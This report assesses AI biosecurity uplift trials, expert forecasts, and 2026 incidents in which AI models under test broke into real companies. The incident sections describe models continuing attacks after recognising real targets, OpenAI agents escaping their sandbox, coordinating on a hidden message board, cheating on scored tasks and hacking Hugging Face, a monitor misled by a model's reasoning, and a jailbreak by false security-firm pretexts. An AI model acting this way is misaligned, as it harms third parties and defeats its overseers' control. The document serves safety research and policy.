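Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or teacher. They had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

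Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The other results favor the models slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one positive result is not strong evidence. They also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of plasmid assembly. After seeing how few people had finished, they designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks.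 From this, they estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access grew more convinced that models would have helped.

### What the trial could have missed

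When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only nine people in the whole trial succeeded, which left it much less able to detect a difference.

The measured ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated after the trial how likely it was to detect effects of different sizes. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

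With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for a significant result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of achieving the main outcome, finishing all three tasks, is small because it is the product of the chances of finishing each, so one or two lucky participants can greatly change the comparison. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2.

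The trial was much better at detecting a very large effect. The MIT framework recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement, and testing whether the data exclude it, which a bare report of "no significant difference" does not do. The top of the trial's interval is well below five, so the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make these novices five times as likely to succeed. It is only weak evidence that the models did not double their chances. How much a doubling would matter depends on how many people would try, which a laboratory trial cannot measure.

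### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, published a different explanation based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looks closely at plasmid assembly. According to the original records, 60 people in the group with models requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, yet only 12 went on to build both plasmids, which looks like a lack of hands-on skill.

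The notebooks showed that many people had requested several DNA fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used wrong fragments and four more used the right fragments with the wrong method. Only the other 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original records implied.

The models often gave wrong advice on choosing the fragments, even though this step only involved comparing sequences on a computer, where a model should be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

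The 41% is best treated as an upper limit, since the people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the lab. The recount also covers only the group with models, so it can't show how much the gap between the groups would have changed with better advice. But it weakens the claim that a lack of hands-on skill stopped most people.

Newer models still make mistakes when they plan this kind of work from start to finish. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan molecular cloning, which involves assembling and copying DNA. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full laboratory protocol. Even with ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it left 14 unsolved. It seldom lacked basic knowledge, but its plans failed because they left out checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely. A novice would probably not know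 to make them either. The benchmark may be harder than the task in the trial, which Hong and colleagues had simplified.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They say pipetting and sterile work take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial supports their claim about basic skills, since more than half the internet group taught themselves to keep human cells alive within eight weeks. An attacker could practice for longer than 39 sessions, but would first need a laboratory.

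### Novices at a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that using models had a large effect on how well novices solved biology problems that could be done entirely at a computer. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, used eight sets of tasks and several models from the same period as the laboratory trial. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

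Novices in the study were roughly three and a half times as accurate with models, at just over 17% compared with about 5% without them. That is a large effect, but the study's headline result is that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate", and a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats those words. The confidence interval given with that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

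On the Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting exam on which models had already beaten the experts, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores. On most sets for which Zhang and colleagues had the data, the best model alone beat the novices using models, so the novices often made the answers worse.

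The models gave no advantage on one set, a long virology design problem. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the task where a model helps most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

According to the study's summary, 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. But in the fuller account, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That figure would include anyone who never ran into a safeguard or didn't think to mention one.

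The two studies measured different things, so both results can be true. A written question ends when the person submits an answer, but laboratory work continues from there, and every later step can fail. Suppose a job has three steps and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, which makes the chance of finishing 12.5%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 75%, the chance of finishing rises only to about 19%. A trial with nine successes would probably not detect a change of that size.

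The difference between knowledge and manual skill doesn't fully explain these results. In one of the computer tasks, which was to design DNA fragments, people with models scored 0.778 on average, compared with 0.167 for those without. In the laboratory trial, people with models of the same generation often used the wrong fragments, although choosing them was also computer work. The people who did the design task could program, and they may have asked for help more effectively or checked the answers better. If so, uplift depends partly on how well people use models, which is likely to improve with practice.

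Machines may also take over some of the hands-on laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), the benchmark with the fragment-design task, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and ran it successfully on a laboratory robot.

### What forecasters expected

Neither study can show how likely a catastrophe is. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Taken at face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to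 at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

Most survey participants did not expect AI to match a top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had done so by April 2025, months after the survey.

The institute asked about safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards. The 0.4% and the 1.5%, which are sometimes compared, come from different scenarios. Under the safeguards, developers would keep the leading models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders.

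Of the safeguards the experts expected to reduce risk, a red team can test only the jailbreak protections before a release. The condition that capable models stay closed soon looked doubtful. James Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025 that scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Much of the risk reduction the experts foresaw therefore depends on screening DNA orders, which no test of a model can provide.

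o3 met the condition, but a later survey by the same institute makes it doubtful that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

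These forecasters also put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although o3 had by then passed the test that the first panel expected would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is loose, because the panels were different and the later definition was slightly wider (it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage). Still, the first panel may have been imagining a model from the 2030s, with many abilities beyond a high exam score. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, but it did not give them a large advantage in their lab work despite its exam result.

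Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

| Panel | Assumption | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts | none | 0.3% |
| 46 experts | AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| 46 experts | AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
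| 46 experts | the same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Later panel | none, before the trial's results | 0.3% |
| Later panel | none, after the trial's results | 0.2% |
| Later panel | a repeat finds 25% success with models and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Later panel | a repeat finds 50% success | 1.3% |

The medians don't reflect how widely the forecasters disagreed. The middle half of the later panel's first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range, although it narrowed after the panel saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Human-caused epidemics of this size are too rare for anyone to have a record of predicting them. The forecasts do show how informed people think the evidence bears on the danger. They think even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because an attacker still has to want to cause one, obtain the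 materials and avoid being caught.

### Models released after a trial ends

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost, since creating the LAB-Bench question set cost more than the trial, an estimated $2.9 million. METR thinks future trials could be faster, but at the present pace they are too slow to run before every release.

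The internet group's result should stay useful for some time, because people with a search engine and no teacher will probably do about as well in 2027 as in 2025. The result for the group with models will go out of date much sooner, since a better model may help more, and it offers little reassurance about GPT-6.2 Astra. The large effect in the computer study is more likely to hold for newer models, which should help at least as much with the same questions unless their safeguards stop them from answering. The later panel expected 7% of people with models to succeed if researchers repeated the laboratory trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that the first figure may be too low, but only a new trial could show whether it is.

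The MIT framework proposes that researchers work out statistically how uplift in past trials varied with models' benchmark scores, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. There are too few comparable trials for this so far. Uplift is also hard to predict from scores, as the mid-2025 models beat experts on the virology exam but made little measurable difference in the laboratory. The predictions would also depend on which benchmarks were used. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information, though a harder group still separates newer models from older ones.

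Developers can also run smaller trials before a release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one in which novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. They did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but it acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier, which justify a weaker conclusion. Comparing the two models can indicate whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from Kimi K3, but it doesn't show how much either improves on a search engine. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

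Most of this evidence also concerns one type of attacker, a novice working alone. James Zhang proposes that testers state in advance what they assume about an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time, because a result for one profile may not hold for another. Trials with novices suit developers' lower thresholds for biological weapons, but not the higher ones, which concern more capable users. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Trained biologists can spot many of the mistakes that misled the novices in Cambridge, so a model might help them a good deal even if it helps novices little.

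## Incidents during tests and misuse after release

Real events can show danger more directly than laboratory tests and trials with people, which measure it under arranged conditions. There is now a record of such events for cyberattacks. The best-documented cases of AI models breaking into real companies by themselves happened during tests that were supposed to be safe.

### Anthropic's four incidents

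On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes the three incidents this search found. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

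All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. The prompt gave Claude a fictional scenario and a target machine and stated that it had no internet access, but did not specify which systems were off limits. Because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. As usual in capability tests, the models ran without classifiers. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked for 10 to 34 hours.

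Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a made-up company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning identified the system as real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

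Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026.

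An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, scanned roughly 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach its intended target, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise. The fourth case was the earliest: in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

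### A misunderstanding, or a fault in the model

In July, Anthropic blamed the first three incidents more on how the tests had been set up and run than on any misalignment in its models. On this view, the testers had told Claude something false and Claude had acted reasonably on it. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped by itself.

By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had altered the evidence the models saw and rerun them from chosen points in the transcripts. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the context, and the copies were much more likely to take them as signs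 of a real system.

Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The faults are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, since it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. But the research model's good behavior was partly luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

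The September explanation is stronger because it rests on experiments, whereas the July explanation relied mostly on the models' written reasoning, taken at face value. Anthropic produced the July explanation within a week of finding the incidents, and an official who had to approve a release that week would have relied on an account that was too favorable. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

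Anthropic also says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it's unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

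### The same tester, and a different one

On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its Muse Spark models had exploited a security flaw at another company during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular." Google confirmed similar incidents on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again in an exercise run by Irregular and again because a fictional company had a real company's name. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's systems, and it used credentials from a public repository to enter the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

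TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping the hacks quiet for months. But Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. If so, Google was silent for closer to two months than four.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and says the company has fixed the causes. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the Anthropic cases as one problem in the testing supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This reasonably accounts for how the models got online, but not for why some of them carried on after recognizing a real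 target. Similar behavior has also turned up in tests that Irregular did not run.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models in late July 2026. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions in all, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

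### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own. This incident was considerably worse than the ones at Irregular, because nobody had left internet access open.

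OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. OpenAI's agents were meant to work in isolation, but they could fetch software from an internal store, and some found ways to use it to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store, and the security team rebuilt it without realizing what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

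The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents had already worked out the answers they needed by cheating. They believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had found the answers, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

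Some agents called the attack unethical and left. Over 90% of those active on the board at the time quickly joined in, though many had recognized that it was out of bounds. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then returned to OpenAI's own network and took full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security alerts detected them on July 19, more than a week after they had first got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought but was not running them on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

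Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on site between them, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI itself, so the public has to rely on the company's account of both.

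### Is testing still safer than not testing?

In 2023, a researcher at ARC, whose evaluation team had tested GPT-4, argued in an online discussion that underestimating a model posed a much larger risk than causing an accident during a test, and thought that careful management could make the difference extreme. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* set a similar condition for the team's work. The team would impose risks on society only if they were small compared with those AI developers imposed, and only for a commensurate benefit.

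The first half of that comparison has changed a great deal. A person supervised GPT-4 step by step and could intervene before anything happened. In 2026, testers let much more capable models work alone for a day or more, sometimes in thousands of copies, and often nobody checked the records until months later. These tests largely lacked the careful management the researcher had in mind.

The comparison probably still holds for the worst outcomes. UK AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of its first alert, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. A released model also has far more users than testers, and some of those users want to do harm. Canceling the tests would not have removed the danger at OpenAI, because the agents first got online during training. OpenAI would also have known less about what its models could do. But the risk from tests is no longer small enough to ignore.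 If a law required testing before every release, more outside companies would handle models with their safeguards off, so the law would have to regulate the tests as well as the models.

In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. The letter refers to models' "successful efforts" to get online from several sealed environments, which describes OpenAI's case better than Meta's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes agents that broke out from models that had internet access because of errors. The two problems need different remedies. A routine check of the connection would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the sealed environment its agents ran in, and the agents got out through unknown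 flaws.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model itself look for ways out first, offline and under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task can be solved, because models facing an impossible one tend to look elsewhere.
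- State what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the surroundings, which may be wrong.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

These rules closely address the faults of 2026, but monitoring can fail. A new monitor that Anthropic tried on the old transcripts missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behavior reliably.

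*Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular considers internet access necessary for testing a model's hacking ability fully. A sealed test may therefore make a model look weaker than it is, which is the error the ARC researcher feared most. UK AISI is trying to keep some of the realism by controlling exactly what each test can reach, and will now require a specific justification for internet access.

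### Misuse of released models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which, unlike in the test incidents, people intended the harm. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results.

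A test before release might well have missed this danger if it measured only what the model could do alone. No model finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's small and poorly defended network, until April 2026. If a regulator in 2025 had blocked only models that could finish it, the model in this campaign would presumably have passed as safe. The attackers did not need a model that could do everything, because they could supply the judgment it lacked. A more useful test would have given the model to skilled hackers and measured how much more they could do with it, as the biology trials did with novices.

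Testing the safeguards would have had a better chance of exposing the weakness. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and red teamers could easily try the same story. The weakness is harder to fix than to find, because real security firms make the same requests, and a model that refused them all would be useless to defenders.

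The security blog mbgsec (2025) questioned Anthropic's account. It accepted that attackers gain a lot from a model that can run existing hacking tools and analyze what they find. But it complained that Anthropic had published no technical data that others could use to investigate, such as traces of the attack to look for in their own networks. It also asked why Chinese attackers who wanted secrecy would use an American company's model when they had plenty of Chinese ones. One possible answer is that Claude was better by enough to justify the risk of exposure. If it was not, keeping Claude off the market would have made little difference to the campaign.

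Limits on access can fail too. The Next Web reports that unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Red teaming the model could not have revealed the weakness, which was in the company's access controls. A rule that allowed a dangerous model to be released only to approved users would depend on such controls, so testers would have to attack them as well.

### What case reports leave out

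Case reports can show that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At UK AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, or about one in five. The second rate is nearly 5,000 times the first, and neither applies to ordinary use. Anthropic's total covers many tests and models, and includes runs in which Claude may never have got online. UK AISI counted lesser actions as well as serious ones, on a hard task with internet access, and an error in some prompts made the task look impossible to complete legitimately.

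Public incident databases don't solve this. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental body's incident monitor, classes the Meta case as harm to property. A second entry on the same case, OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), states that no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would count this event twice, once with damage and once without.

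Many other events probably go uncounted. When Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had broken into, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. The January incident came to light only in August, and only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. The public learns about misuse mainly from companies that monitor their own customers and choose what to publish. Nobody can monitor what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

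It is also hard to say what the espionage group would have done without the model, since a state that wants to spy on 30 organizations can hire people to do it. Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% describes how the attackers divided the work. It doesn't show how many of the break-ins they would have managed with other tools, or how much longer they would have taken. The test incidents would not have happened without the model, because no person was trying to attack those companies. Researchers can also rerun the model with different evidence, as Anthropic did.

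## What a clean red-team result can prove

Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal the recklessness that Claude Mythos 5 later showed. When a red team finds nothing wrong, the model may be safe, but the team may also have made too few attempts or the wrong ones. Engineers and drug regulators faced the problem of too few attempts long before AI developers did, and statisticians can say a good deal about it, but it is harder to allow for the wrong attempts.

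### No harm in n attempts

Suppose testers make n attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and each attempt has the same chance h of succeeding, whatever happened in the others. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − h)ⁿ. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand (h = 0.1%) has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to all 520.

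The same formula gives an upper limit on h after a clean run. At 95% confidence, the limit is the harm rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − h)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small h, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so the limit is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. For 520 clean attempts the limit is just under 0.6%, and for 2,100 it is 0.14%. To show that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million clean ones.

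Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, of any report of zero events, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three addresses only the first question. If an automatic scorer misses half of a model's harmful answers, the formula does not correct for the error.

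A limit of 0.6% can also allow harmful successes when many people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. If one request in a million resembled the testers' attempts, a billion requests a day would include a thousand such attempts, and at a rate of 0.6% about six would succeed. That would be a serious problem if the model gave usable instructions for a weapon, though hardly one if it was only rude.

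Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how much a period without failures can show about software in aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill people. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). If the same formula holds for red teaming, a thousand hours of failed attacks would give even odds that the next thousand hours of similar attacks will fail too. If attackers then spend a million hours on the released model, the chance that it withstands them all is about one in a thousand.

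### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit on the harm rate isn't enough for an official to decide whether to allow a release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the decision as a choice between two hypotheses. Either the model is unsafe and has a harm rate of h, or it is acceptable and has a lower rate, rh, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly sets r at 0.5, so the acceptable model has half the harm rate of the unsafe one.

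The likelihood ratio, Λ, is the chance of a clean result if the model is unsafe, divided by the chance of a clean result if it is acceptable:

Λ = [(1 − h) / (1 − rh)]ⁿ

The odds that a model is dangerous after a clean test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.01 cuts them a hundredfold. For 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who put the chance of danger at 50% before the test would still put it at about 44% after a clean run.

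How small Λ has to be depends on the stakes. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model, counted in units of one needless delay to an acceptable one, and let O be the odds of danger before the test. Release is the cheaper choice once the odds have fallen to 1/L, so Λ must be no larger than τ = 1/(L × O). The number of clean attempts this takes is

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − h) / (1 − rh)] ≈ −ln τ / [h(1 − r)]

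If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a needless delay, and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. Kaur gives the sample sizes for that case:

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to test for harms that an unsafe model would cause once in a hundred requests, but far too few to test for harms it would cause once in a thousand.

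Each tenfold fall in the harm rate requires ten times as many prompts, so testers eventually run out of money or time. Kaur sets the practical limit at 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of danger if the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. By the same formula, it can cut the odds a hundredfold only if the rate is at least about one in 11,000. When the rate is too low for the reduction they need, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons is that rare, because the true rates are contested and largely unmeasured.

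These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If "acceptable" meant a model that never did harm, 459 prompts would be enough at the 1% rate instead of 915. If it meant a model only a tenth less harmful than the unsafe one, testers would need about 4,560. Someone with a lower starting suspicion, who put the chance of danger at 10% before the test, would need about 480. Kaur takes the harm rates from sparse published estimates, and admits that the mathematics is elementary and the central formula dates from 1983. The limit of 100,000 is also a judgment about budgets. A program can write that many prompts cheaply, but they are unlikely to be independent.

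The paper also defends benchmarks against critics who think them nearly worthless. It calculates that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence of safety than a run with one harmful answer. This is correct but less impressive than it sounds, because a run with one harmful answer can also point toward safety. At a rate of 1%, the unsafe model would give about five harmful answers in 520 and the acceptable one between two and three. Red teaming can also test whether a model can do something at all, and a single confirmed success proves that it can. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". Much of the evidence on dangerous capability is of this type. For example, one success showed that GPT-6 Astra could take over UK AISI's hardened network, though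 no number of failed attempts could have ruled this out.

### Extrapolating from failures too rare to see

A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it on another try, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic, use this randomness to learn more from a clean test. They estimate each prompt's chance, q, of producing the harmful answer, then study how the highest values of q grow as the number of prompts increases.

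They convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. In their data, the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores from a small test and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 samples to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, their method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

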